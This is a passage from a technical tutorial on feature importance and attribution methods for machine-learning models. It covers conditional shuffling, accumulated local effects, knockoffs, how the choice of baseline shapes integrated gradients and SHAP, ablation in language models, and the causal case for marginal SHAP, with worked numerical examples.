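2. Regress the normal scores of feature j on those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the residuals of this regression and add them back to its predictions.
4. Convert each result to the value at the same percentile of the original column.

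For a case in the simulation with x₂ at its 90th percentile, the regression predicts a normal score of 0.9 × 1.28, or 1.15, for x₁. The residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), about 0.44. If the case receives a residual of −0.44, its new score is about 0.72, the 76th percentile, so x₁ becomes 0.76. x₁ stays between 0 and 1 whatever the residual.

Borgonovo and colleagues state that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula. The normal scores are then jointly normal, so the residuals are independent of the predictors, and a residual from one case is equally plausible in any other. The guarantee fails if, for example, income predicts spending closely among the poor but loosely among the rich, because shuffling would then give some poor households a residual that only occurs among rich ones.

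They tried the algorithm on the ten-feature simulation with the same three kinds of model. Their simulated reference value for x₁ and x₂ is 0.033, close to the 0.034 calculated above. With restricted shuffling, the scores from the linear model and the network were very close to the reference values. The forest's scores were more variable. It was also the least accurate model, explaining 85 percent of the variance in new data, compared with 99 percent for the others. A version with knockoffs, synthetic features described below, gave similar results.

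The test is favourable because the simulated features have exactly the Gaussian copula that the guarantee requires. The linear model's score for x₁ was about four-fifths lower under restricted shuffling than under ordinary shuffling, even though the model makes almost no extrapolation error. The score fell because restricted shuffling measures a different quantity, the importance of x₁ given the other features. In the forest, restricted shuffling also removes a substantial extrapolation error.

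### The case that conditional scores understate importance

Zhu and Apley consider the fall itself a defect. For features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional score is 2β²(1 − ρ²), which goes to zero as ρ approaches 1 or −1, no matter how large the coefficient β is. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have coefficients of 1 and an independent feature X₃ has a coefficient of 0.5. Once ρ exceeds 0.87, X₁ scores lower than X₃, although a one-unit change in X₁ moves the output twice as far as the same change in X₃. In their view, if a feature enters the model only through a term of its own, its importance should be the variance of that term.

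Their alternative builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020 for plotting a feature's effect. ALE divides the range of feature j into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, it moves feature j from one end of the interval to the other, leaves the other features at their real values and records the change in the model's output, so every evaluation stays close to a real case. Adding up the average changes from left to right produces a curve, and the variance of the curve over the data measures the feature's effect apart from interactions.

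Averaging can hide interactions, so the new measure also keeps the individual changes. It links cases from neighbouring intervals into paths, preferring cases whose other features are similar, and adds up the changes along each path to give a curve. If the feature interacts with others, the curves differ between paths, and the variance across all the curves is larger than the variance of the average curve. For a linear model, every curve has slope βⱼ and the score is βⱼ² Var(Xⱼ), which is half the shuffling score and doesn't depend on the correlation between features.

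In one experiment, Zhu and Apley placed 200 cases close to the line x₁ = x₂, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a neural network. They repeated this 100 times. On average, both shuffling and the new measure correctly rated the two features as about equal. But relative to its average, the shuffling score varied two to four times as much from one repetition to the next. In its worst run, shuffling gave 0.20 to x₁ and 0.93 to x₂, where the worst run of the new measure gave 0.20 and 0.38. (These are square roots of the scores, as are the next figures.)

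Another experiment used 10,000 cases and four features, two of them, x₂ and x₃, correlated at 0.9. The function has terms of equal variance in x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an interaction between x₁ and x₂, so x₁ and x₂ should tie for first place. The results for a random forest were:

| Feature | Shuffling | ALE with connected paths |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| x₂ | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| x₃ | 2.01 | 1.24 |
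| x₄ (not in the function) | 0.15 | 0.04 |

With the forest, shuffling wrongly ranked x₃ above x₂. With a neural network of similar accuracy, shuffling ranked all the features correctly, which is consistent with the explanation that the error came from the forest's predictions at points far from the data. The new measure was also faster, taking about three seconds per feature for these models, compared with ten seconds to a minute for 50 rounds of shuffling.

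These experiments are good evidence against shuffling, but they don't test conditional importance. Zhu and Apley left it out because they regard it as unsuitable in principle, and their definition of the right answer would have counted against it anyway. Borgonovo and colleagues' rerun shows how much the assessment of a method depends on that definition. An index they built from local effects gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which is far from the conditional reference values but exactly the result Zhu and Apley would want.

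The ALE measure doesn't resolve the problem of copied features either. For the bank's three equivalent models, its scores for the two income columns would be 1 and 0, ¼ and ¼, and 9 and 4. These scores correctly describe each function's slope, so they depend on which function the fitting procedure produced. Conditional importance is zero for both columns in all three models. An auditor who wants to know how strongly the output responds to a feature should prefer the ALE measure, while a bank deciding whether to keep paying for a second source of income data needs LOCO or conditional importance. These last two methods underestimate importance only if they are used to answer the auditor's question.

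### Testing whether a score is zero

A score estimated from a sample is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a statistical test. The usual test averages the difference in loss over the test cases, divides that average by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain why this fails for useless features. A good model hardly uses a feature that adds nothing, so replacing the feature hardly changes any prediction. As the model improves, the differences in loss all shrink towards zero, and so does their variance. The central limit theorem, which justifies the normal distribution, then no longer applies. LOCO has the same problem because its two models converge on the same predictions. Statisticians have repaired the test by training LOCO's two models on separate data or by enlarging the standard error. The first repair makes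 it considerably harder to detect features that matter.

In 2025, Reyero Lobo and colleagues showed that conditional importance has a property they call double robustness. We can identify a useless feature if either the predictive model or the model of the feature is good. If the predictive model doesn't use the feature, even badly chosen replacements leave its output unchanged. If the replacements come from the right distribution, the average loss on fresh data stays the same even when the predictive model is poor.

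Knockoffs approach the problem through symmetry. They are synthetic versions of all the features, constructed so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the columns unchanged. The analyst gives each feature a statistic Wⱼ that is positive if the real feature looks more important than its knockoff. For a useless feature, the sign of Wⱼ is a coin flip, so the number of features with Wⱼ below −t estimates how many useless ones lie above t. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

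(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features above it. With 30 features above t and 2 below −t, the ratio is 3/30, or 10 percent. On average, at most a share q of the selected features will be useless. But good knockoffs are hard to construct, and simply swapping them into a trained model and comparing losses doesn't produce statistics with the required symmetry.

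Semi-knockoffs, the method that Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose, compare two altered versions of the data. Both replace the values of feature j with predictions from a regression plus shuffled residuals. The first regression uses only the other features, and the second also uses the outcome. If feature j carries no extra information about the outcome, the outcome doesn't help to predict the feature, and the two versions have the same distribution. If the feature does carry extra information, the version that uses the outcome should produce lower losses. A rank-based test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, then compares the losses in pairs. Since neither version contains the original values of feature j, the analyst can use the same data for training and testing, which helps in small samples.

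The p-values are guaranteed to be exactly valid only if both regressions are known perfectly. For estimated regressions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses converge for useless features. They conjecture from a double-robustness result that the error rates remain under control.

Burk and colleagues compared permutation and conditional importance on 5,000 simulated cases with y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise, where x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and x₄ is irrelevant. In a random forest, x₂ had a permutation score of 0.15 and a conditional score, computed with knockoffs, of 0.004. Neither x₂ nor x₄ was significant in a t-test, with p-values of 0.11 and 0.40. Reyero Lobo and colleagues criticise this kind of t-test. It gave the right answer here, but one example is little evidence of its error rate.

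By contrast, LOCO with a rank-based test gave x₂ and x₄ p-values below one in a million, even though their scores were tiny, 0.002 and 0.004 compared with 0.75 for x₁. The forest did predict slightly worse when either column was removed. This is probably because the software's default number of candidate features at each split depends on the number of inputs, and falls from two to one when one of the four is removed. Permute-and-relearn would have kept it at two.

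## Choosing a baseline

The scores discussed so far measure how much the model's error rises over many cases. A local attribution instead compares the model's output for one case with its output for a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the features. It therefore explains why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the baseline.

The bank's model gives 78 points to a high earner who owns her home. If the baseline is a low earner who rents and scores 40, her income gets 24 points of the difference and her housing 14. If it is a low earner who owns a home and scores 50, income gets all 28 points. If it is a high earner who rents and scores 60, housing gets all 18. The model and the applicant are the same each time, but each baseline changes the difference being explained.

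### Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the method in this example baseline Shapley. It is the Shapley formula with the value function

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_N∖S)

where x is the case and x′ is the baseline. The features in S keep their values from the case, and the others take theirs from the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. This method moves from the baseline to the case in a straight line, changing all the features together, and adds up each feature's share of the change in output:

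IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with feature i alone. The integral averages this rate over the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, the features' shares at each point sum to the change in output there, so the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 200 points on the line.

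The straight line from the baseline to the input comes from game theory. Suppose we cut each feature's change from its baseline value into a thousand small steps and let every step join the game as a separate player, in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of each feature's steps has joined, so the partly changed input stays close to the line. For a smooth model, as the steps shrink, the sum of the Shapley values for a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out the theory of such games in the 1970s. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) applies it to models whose input is a continuous field, such as airflow, so that attributions to a region do not depend on how finely a grid divides it.

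Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients can divide the same change in output differently. Suppose a model outputs the amount by which x₁ + x₂ exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the case (1, 3), the output rises by 1. Neither feature takes the sum above 3 alone, so baseline Shapley gives each ½. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the case. Along it, x₂ moves three times as far as x₁ and the model responds equally to both, so x₂ gets ¾ and x₁ gets ¼.

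Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients also behave differently when features are correlated. In the earlier example of a square with two empty corners, take a case at (0.9, 0.9) and a baseline at (0.1, 0.1). Baseline Shapley evaluates the model at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), where there is no data. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the case, which stays inside the band of real cases. But it still uses partial derivatives, which describe what happens when one feature moves without the other, so staying close to the data doesn't settle how to divide credit between copies of a feature. The bank's three models with duplicate income columns agree at every point on the line, but for an applicant one unit above the baseline, each model's attributions equal its own coefficients.

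Integrated gradients also requires a model with informative gradients. A decision tree's output is constant within each rectangular region of the input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Stiller and colleagues note that the method therefore gives every feature a score of zero, both for trees and for thresholded outputs such as a decision to approve or refuse.

### What the axioms settle

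The case for both methods rests on axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should supposedly have. Of the seven that Sundararajan and Najmi list, the two methods share five:

- Dummy: an unused feature gets zero.
- Efficiency: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features interchangeably and they have equal values in the case and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. (Frye, Rowat and Feige give up this axiom in *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (2020) to make room for causal knowledge.)
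- Affine scale invariance: a feature's units and zero point make no difference.

The methods differ on the other two axioms. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. In the example with the threshold of 3, integrated gradients gave proportional attributions, but baseline Shapley did not.

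Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. Baseline Shapley satisfies this, but integrated gradients can violate it. For example, a model could output x₂ when x₁ is above 1 and zero otherwise, with the jump smoothed slightly so that gradients exist. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline, here (0, 0), to the input, where x₂ is 1. If x₁ is just above 1 at the input, the line crosses the threshold near its end, when x₂ is almost 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of almost 1. Raising x₁ to 2 lowers its attribution to ½, because the line now crosses the threshold halfway, when x₂ is ½. Baseline Shapley gives x₁ an attribution of ½ in both cases.

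The axioms can help an analyst choose a method but not a baseline. Efficiency holds for any baseline x′. Symmetry has a condition on the baseline, and proportionality applies only when the baseline is zero, but neither gives a reason to prefer one baseline to another.

Under affine scale invariance, changing a feature's units leaves its attribution unchanged only if the analyst also converts the baseline. This is a weakness of the usual default of zero, because zero can represent a different value in the new units. Someone who switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and keeps a baseline of zero has moved the baseline to −17.8 °C. If the model adds one point per degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets 20 points with the first baseline and 37.8 with the second.

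Some methods use a baseline that the analyst doesn't specify. A popular shortcut multiplies each input by its gradient. In a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, this gives wᵢxᵢ, which is the integrated gradient with a baseline of zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classes the shortcut as attribution with an implicit baseline, unlike integrated gradients and SHAP, where the user chooses the baseline.

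### One product, three baselines

A small example shows how far the baseline can change the result. Let f = x₁x₂ and explain the output of 2 at x = (2, 1) with baseline Shapley. The two middle columns give the output when only one feature has its value from the case:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Only x₁ from the case | Only x₂ from the case | Attributions to x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
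| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 2 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 and −3 |

For the last row, the calculation is

φ₁ = ½ (6 − 3) + ½ (2 − 1) = 2

φ₂ = ½ (1 − 3) + ½ (2 − 6) = −3

Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for this function, (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ + x′₂)/2 for x₁ and (x₂ − x′₂)(x₁ + x′₁)/2 for x₂.

With the baseline (2, 0), x₁ gets zero although doubling it would double the output. In any model, a feature gets zero if it has the same value in the case and the baseline, because baseline Shapley replaces its value with the same value, and the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in integrated gradients is zero. A zero attribution can therefore mean that the model ignores the feature or that the feature doesn't differ from the baseline.

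The attribution to x₂ goes from 2 to −3 when the baseline changes from (2, 0) to (1, 3). It becomes negative because x₂ is below its new baseline value of 3, which makes the output lower than it would be at that value. Raising x₂ still increases the output, from 2 to 2.2 when x₂ goes from 1 to 1.1.

In image models, each pixel is a feature and the usual baseline is a black image. A black pixel matches this baseline, so it gets no credit even if the model relies on it. If a classifier recognises a flat-coated retriever by its black coat, the attribution map will leave the darkest parts of the coat blank. A white baseline would give those pixels credit, but would give none to pure white pixels, such as those in the whitest parts of a polar bear.

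### What counts as absent

Each common baseline represents a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) takes this point from earlier work on integrated gradients.

A zero baseline treats a missing feature as a signal with no strength. That makes sense for word counts, where zero means that the word doesn't occur, but not for age or blood pressure, where zero doesn't describe a living patient. Preprocessing also changes what zero means. If the analyst has standardised the features by subtracting each one's mean, a zero baseline sets each feature to its mean.

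Using the mean as the baseline gives a missing feature a typical value. A feature at its average then gets no credit, even if the model responds strongly to average values. The averages together may also describe no real person. In the bank's table, the mean applicant has a housing value of 0.5, halfway between owning a home and not owning one. The bank's score is 40 + 20 × income + 10 × housing + 8 × income × housing, which gives this applicant 57 points, while the average score is 58.2. The gap of 1.2 is the interaction coefficient, 8, times the covariance of income and housing, 0.15. It would be zero if the two features were independent.

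For images, the baseline can be a blurred copy of the picture, which represents absence as the loss of fine detail. It keeps the colours and layout, so it looks less strange than a black rectangle. But a pixel in the middle of a clear sky hardly changes when we blur the image, so it gets almost no credit. A blurred elephant may also still be recognisable, and then the comparison doesn't show the effect of removing the elephant.

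Random noise has no single colour that the method always ignores, but it looks like nothing in the training data, and the attributions change with each draw. Noise may not be a neutral input for the model, either. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, filled whole images with various baselines and found that the classifier confidently predicted some class for most of them. An attribution against such a baseline explains why the model predicted, say, a retriever rather than the class it predicted for the baseline.

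When the baseline is another case from the data, an absent feature takes that case's value. Such a baseline is realistic, but comparing against a single randomly chosen case is arbitrary.

Martino and Tschiatschek instead define absence by the model's output, using as their reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method changes the input step by step to move the prediction towards this reference, and integrates gradients along the way. A user can also set a different target, such as a tie between two classes, which makes the contrast explicit. The method removes the need to choose an empty image, but the reference still depends on the list of classes. Roughly 120 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are dog breeds, so giving every class the same probability implies about a 12 percent chance that the picture shows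 a dog.

### Averaging over many baselines

We can make the comparison less arbitrary by averaging over many baselines. Expected gradients does this for integrated gradients:

EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − X′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (X′ + α(x − X′)) ]

Here X′ is a random baseline, usually a row of the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the baselines.

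The same averaging turns baseline Shapley into marginal SHAP. Write v_x′ for the value function with baseline x′. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights, so the average of the Shapley values is the Shapley value of the average:

E[φᵢ(v_X′)] = φᵢ(E[v_X′])

E[v_X′(S)] = E[f(x_S, X′_N∖S)]

The second line is the value function of marginal SHAP, which takes the absent features from a random row regardless of the present features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this average "random baseline Shapley" and find it implicit in an equation in Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper.

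The bank's table confirms the identity. For the high earner with a home, the four possible baselines give:

| Baseline | Share of applicants | Income | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner who rents | 0.4 | 24 | 14 |
| Low earner with a home | 0.1 | 28 | 0 |
| High earner who rents | 0.1 | 0 | 18 |
| High earner with a home | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 12.4 | 7.4 |

The first section obtained the same 12.4 and 7.4 by drawing the missing feature from its marginal distribution.

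Choosing a background distribution is therefore also choosing a baseline, one made of many weighted references instead of a single one. If the bank uses only renters as the background, income gets 19.2 points and housing gets 14.8. If it uses only homeowners, income gets 5.6 and housing gets zero. Someone who wanted to hide the role of housing could choose the homeowner background without changing the model.

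The model's inputs can be unrealistic even when every baseline is a real case. Baseline Shapley combines feature values from two different cases, and expected gradients blends the two, which for photographs would produce a double exposure. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations, but it does not average over one fixed set of baselines, because the distribution of the absent features depends on which features are present.

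### Baselines in the tests

The most common tests for image attributions, deletion and insertion, can't independently identify the best baseline because they need a baseline themselves to replace pixels. Deletion replaces pixels in order of attributed importance and records how fast the model's confidence falls. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, restores the most important pixels first and records how fast the confidence rises.

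Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and scored them by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet images. The method that scored best depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

In a linear model, setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so deletion with zeros favours methods that rank pixels by wᵢxᵢ, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the expected change is wᵢ/2, which doesn't depend on the pixel's value. Methods that rank pixels by the gradient alone are then optimal. Suppose two pixels have weights of 1 and 3 and values of 0.9 and 0.1. Zeroing the first pixel changes the output more than zeroing the second (0.9 compared with 0.3), but adding noise to the second changes it more on average (1.5 compared with 0.5).

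Insertion gave a steadier ranking of the methods. Picard and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the test. The test begins with an image unlike anything in the training data, and the first steps, while the image is still far from that data, account for 80 percent of the score on average. A method can score well by making the image look ordinary again in few steps. Like shuffling features, the test partly measures how the model behaves on strange inputs.

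An image baseline should remove information without making the image look strange, but existing baselines trade one goal against the other. Filling a deleted region with a generated patch that matches its surroundings doesn't solve this. Suppose a classifier separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Whether the test deletes the snow or the animal, the generator fills the gap with snow. The patch restores whatever can be inferred from the rest of the image, just as redrawing a feature conditional on the others preserves the information it shares with them.

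They propose a baseline image optimised so that the model's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It removed information more efficiently and stayed closer to the training data than existing baselines did, but they designed it to meet those two criteria. The image varies greatly from model to model, which is evidence against any single image being neutral for all models.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how the attribution's own baseline affects its test score. They used 500 ImageNet images and ResNet18, a smaller classifier. The score is insertion minus deletion, so higher is better:

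| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided and spectral versions replace the straight line with other paths. The guided path favours features with small gradients, and Kim and colleagues' spectral path adds an image's coarse structure before its details. With a black baseline, the spectral version leads the ordinary one by 0.19, but with a blurred baseline the lead shrinks to 0.01. With the mean colour as the baseline, the guided version comes first. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path could therefore come from using a black baseline for the comparison.

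These scores come from insertion and deletion tests, which can favour attributions whose baseline resembles the values the test uses to replace pixels. They therefore don't establish that blurring is the right baseline for integrated gradients.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested twelve baselines with their own method on two classifiers. Constant images, such as black or the average colour, gave similar results. Scores on insertion, deletion and a related test stayed within 4 percent of one another, and the overlap between the attributed region and the object's true outline stayed within about 8 percent. These results seem at first to suggest that baselines hardly matter.

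Other baselines had larger effects, which also depended on the model. With EVA-02, a transformer, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31 percent compared with black, and rearranging blocks of the image reduced it by 80 percent. With ResNet101, no baseline reduced the overlap by more than about 15 percent, and uniform noise gave the highest overlap.

The good agreement among constant baselines probably doesn't carry over to ordinary integrated gradients. Myana and colleagues drop the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ and divide each change in output among the pixels using weights that grow with the squared gradient. A black pixel can therefore get credit even with a black baseline. But the weights are never exactly zero, so a pixel that the model ignores also gets a little credit, which violates the dummy axiom.

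### Behaviour near the input

People often read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Higgs and colleagues tested how well different methods answer that and other questions. They trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and derived reference explanations from its equations. They concluded that sensitivity methods, which measure the response to a small change, and attribution methods answer different questions and don't approximate a single true explanation.

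In a linear model, it is easy to get from one answer to the other. The attribution to feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so dividing it by the distance from the baseline gives the coefficient. For flexible models, no such conversion works in general. Take two models that depend only on income, t:

f(t) = 10t

g(t) = 30t − 20t²

Models f and g both output 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 10 for an applicant with t = 1. Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give income 10 points in both models, because the attributions must sum to the difference between the two outputs and no other feature affects it. But a small rise in income from t = 1 increases f by 10 points per unit and lowers g at the same rate.

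*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes that the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. Under these assumptions, inferring a model's behaviour near an input from its attributions can be no better than random guessing. Averaging over a background doesn't help, because a flexible class contains models with the same output for the applicant and the same average output over the background, but opposite slopes at the applicant.

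The theorem concerns what attributions can guarantee over a class of models. It doesn't show that they usually mislead about the models people train, which may be smooth enough for the attributions to point in the right direction, but the user would need separate evidence that they do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on it. If the bank wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, it can increase the income in her record and run the model again.

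### Ablating parts of a language model

Researchers who study how language models work internally face the same choice of baseline. To find out whether a component matters for a task, they ablate it, which means they replace its output with something else, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it performs. The component might be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another.

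Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. During training, the later layers adapted to the component's usual output, which may be far from zero. A component that produces almost the same output for every text carries no information about the text, but zeroing it can still ruin the predictions. Mean ablation avoids this by inserting the component's average output. That average may be a value the component never produces, as when its outputs form two distant clusters.

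Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced for another text. The component can produce this value, but the value may not fit the rest of the computation. The choice of the other text also determines what the test measures. If the texts differ only in that one mentions Paris and the other Rome, the test measures only the component's role in distinguishing between the two cities.

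Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, replace a component's output with the constant that causes the least damage on average. No constant could prevent the remaining damage, so it measures how much the model relies on the output varying from text to text. A component that always outputs the same constant scores close to zero, even if the model needs that constant. An engineer who plans to shrink the model by deleting components without replacing their outputs would need zero ablation to find out that this component must be kept.

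## The causal formulation of feature relevance

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined the value function with the conditional distribution of the absent features. That distribution is hard to estimate, so their software drew from the marginal distribution instead. They justified this as an approximation that works if the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve on the approximation by estimating the conditional distribution directly.

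Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019, against these researchers, that the approximation was the right definition from the start, even for strongly correlated features, and that the conditional version was a mistake. They treat a feature's relevance to a model's output as a causal question, and a conditional distribution doesn't describe causal effects. Their paper appeared in 2020 at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning.

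### Inputs, real features and relevance

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The model's inputs cause its output.
2. A model input is distinct from the real feature that it records.
3. An input is relevant to the extent that the output changes when someone sets the input.
4. Setting some inputs leaves the others at their natural joint distribution.

Therefore, v(S) should be the expected output when someone sets the inputs in S to their values in the case being explained. Janzing and colleagues show that this equals the marginal expectation, and that calculating it requires no causal knowledge of the world outside the computer.

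The claim that a model's inputs cause its output seems trivial, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about causes in the world. Suppose a model predicts a disease from its symptoms. The disease causes the patient's symptoms, but the recorded symptoms cause the model's prediction, and only this second relation matters for the argument.

Separating inputs from real features lets us talk about changing one without the other. We write X̃ⱼ for the real feature and Xⱼ for the input. In normal use they are equal. For example, when an applicant owns a home, the housing field contains a 1. But if a clerk types a 1 for a tenant, the input is 1 even though the tenant rents.

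On this account, we measure the relevance of the housing field by changing its value and seeing how the score changes. When the clerk changes the housing field, the income field stays the same, so any change in the score comes from housing. The average score of homeowners doesn't isolate this effect, because most homeowners in the bank's table have high incomes and would score well even if the model ignored housing.

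The argument depends mostly on the premise about relevance. Someone can accept the other three premises and still prefer conditional SHAP if they want to know what they can infer about the output from a feature's value, rather than how that value affects the output.

### Deriving the marginal expectation

The derivation uses back-door adjustment, Pearl's rule for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data. A back-door path from X to the output is a path in a causal graph that starts with an arrow pointing into X and can follow later arrows in either direction. Such a path can make X correlate with the output even if X has no effect on it. We can remove this correlation by adjusting for a set of variables if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every back-door path.

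Janzing and colleagues begin with a graph in which a hidden variable Z influences three inputs, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which together determine the output. To find the effect of setting X₁, we have to deal with two back-door paths:

X₁ ← Z → X₂ → output

X₁ ← Z → X₃ → output

Observing a high X₁ tells us something about Z, and therefore about X₂ and X₃, which affect the output themselves. Holding X₂ and X₃ fixed blocks both paths, and neither is an effect of X₁. The adjustment is therefore

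E[output | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ over x₂, x₃ of E[output | x₁, x₂, x₃] P(x₂, x₃)

Since Z doesn't appear in the formula, nobody has to measure it. Replacing P(x₂, x₃) with P(x₂, x₃ | x₁) would give the observed average instead, as it did for the homeowners' repayment rate.

The graph for a prediction model has an arrow from each real feature X̃ⱼ to its own input Xⱼ and from every input to the output. It has no arrows between inputs. The real features can influence one another or share causes in any way. The intervention do(X_S = x_S) deletes the arrows into the inputs in S and fixes those inputs at x_S.

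Every back-door path from an input in S leads back to its real feature and on to other real features, and it can reach the output only through an input outside S. Adjusting for the inputs outside S therefore blocks all the paths, whatever the relations among the real features. Once all the inputs are fixed, the output is simply f of those inputs, so

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ over x_N∖S of f(x_S, x_N∖S) P(x_N∖S) = E[f(x_S, X_N∖S)]

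The last expression is the value function of marginal SHAP.

In the bank's table, half the applicants have a high income. If a clerk enters "owns a home" for everyone, the average score is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 78 = 64. The average among real homeowners is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 78 = 72.4, which is 8.4 points higher because 80% of them have a high income.

Working with a model also removes a difficulty of ordinary causal inference. Back-door adjustment for a real outcome needs the average outcome for every combination of values, which the data can't provide for combinations that never occur. With a model, the analyst can run f on any combination. The output may be meaningless for combinations that never occur, and the main objection to marginal SHAP starts from this concern.

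### Dependence among the absent features

The intervention removes the dependence between the present and absent features but keeps the dependence among the absent ones. The word "marginal" can obscure this. Here it refers to the joint distribution of all the absent features, without conditioning on the present ones, so we draw the absent features together rather than separately.

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows the difference. Let f = x₁x₂, where the features are either both 0 or both 1, each with probability ½. If we draw the two jointly, the average output is ½. If we draw them separately, both are 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average is ¼. The attributions for the case (1, 1) then sum to ¾, even though its output is only ½ above the average over real cases.

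*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, lists separate draws as a distinct method, called joint-marginal, and notes that it produces even more unrealistic inputs. The analysts in the study still rated it the clearest variant. The audit also describes marginal SHAP as an intervention in a causal graph with no dependencies between features, which is looser than what Janzing and colleagues assume. Their graph has no arrows between inputs, but the inputs can be as strongly correlated as the real features behind them.

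The SHAP software that Janzing and colleagues used keeps the dependence by copying all the absent values from the same row of data.

### Two features that are always equal

The central example in the 2019 paper is a model that ignores one of its two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, X₂ always equals X₁, and each is 0 or 1 with probability ½. To explain the output at (1, 1), we need v for every set of present features:

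| Present features | v with conditional draws | v with marginal draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | ½ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when X₂ is present alone. Conditional draws use the fact that X₂ = 1 implies X₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1. Marginal draws leave X₁ at 0 half the time, so the expected output is ½. The Shapley formula with conditional draws gives

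φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

φ₂ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

With marginal draws it gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − ½) = ½

φ₂ = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use, while marginal SHAP gives it none. At (0, 0), the nonzero attributions have the same sizes but are negative.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument by examining what conditional SHAP values would require to be effects of setting inputs. Setting X₂ to 1 would have to change X₁ to 1 as well, as if there were a causal arrow from X₂ to X₁. Setting X₁ would require the opposite arrow. He shows that with two features, conditional SHAP is the average of the attributions under these two incompatible graphs. In the example, an arrow from X₁ to X₂ would give ½ to X₁ and 0 to X₂, the opposite arrow would give 0 and ½, and the average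 is ¼ each.

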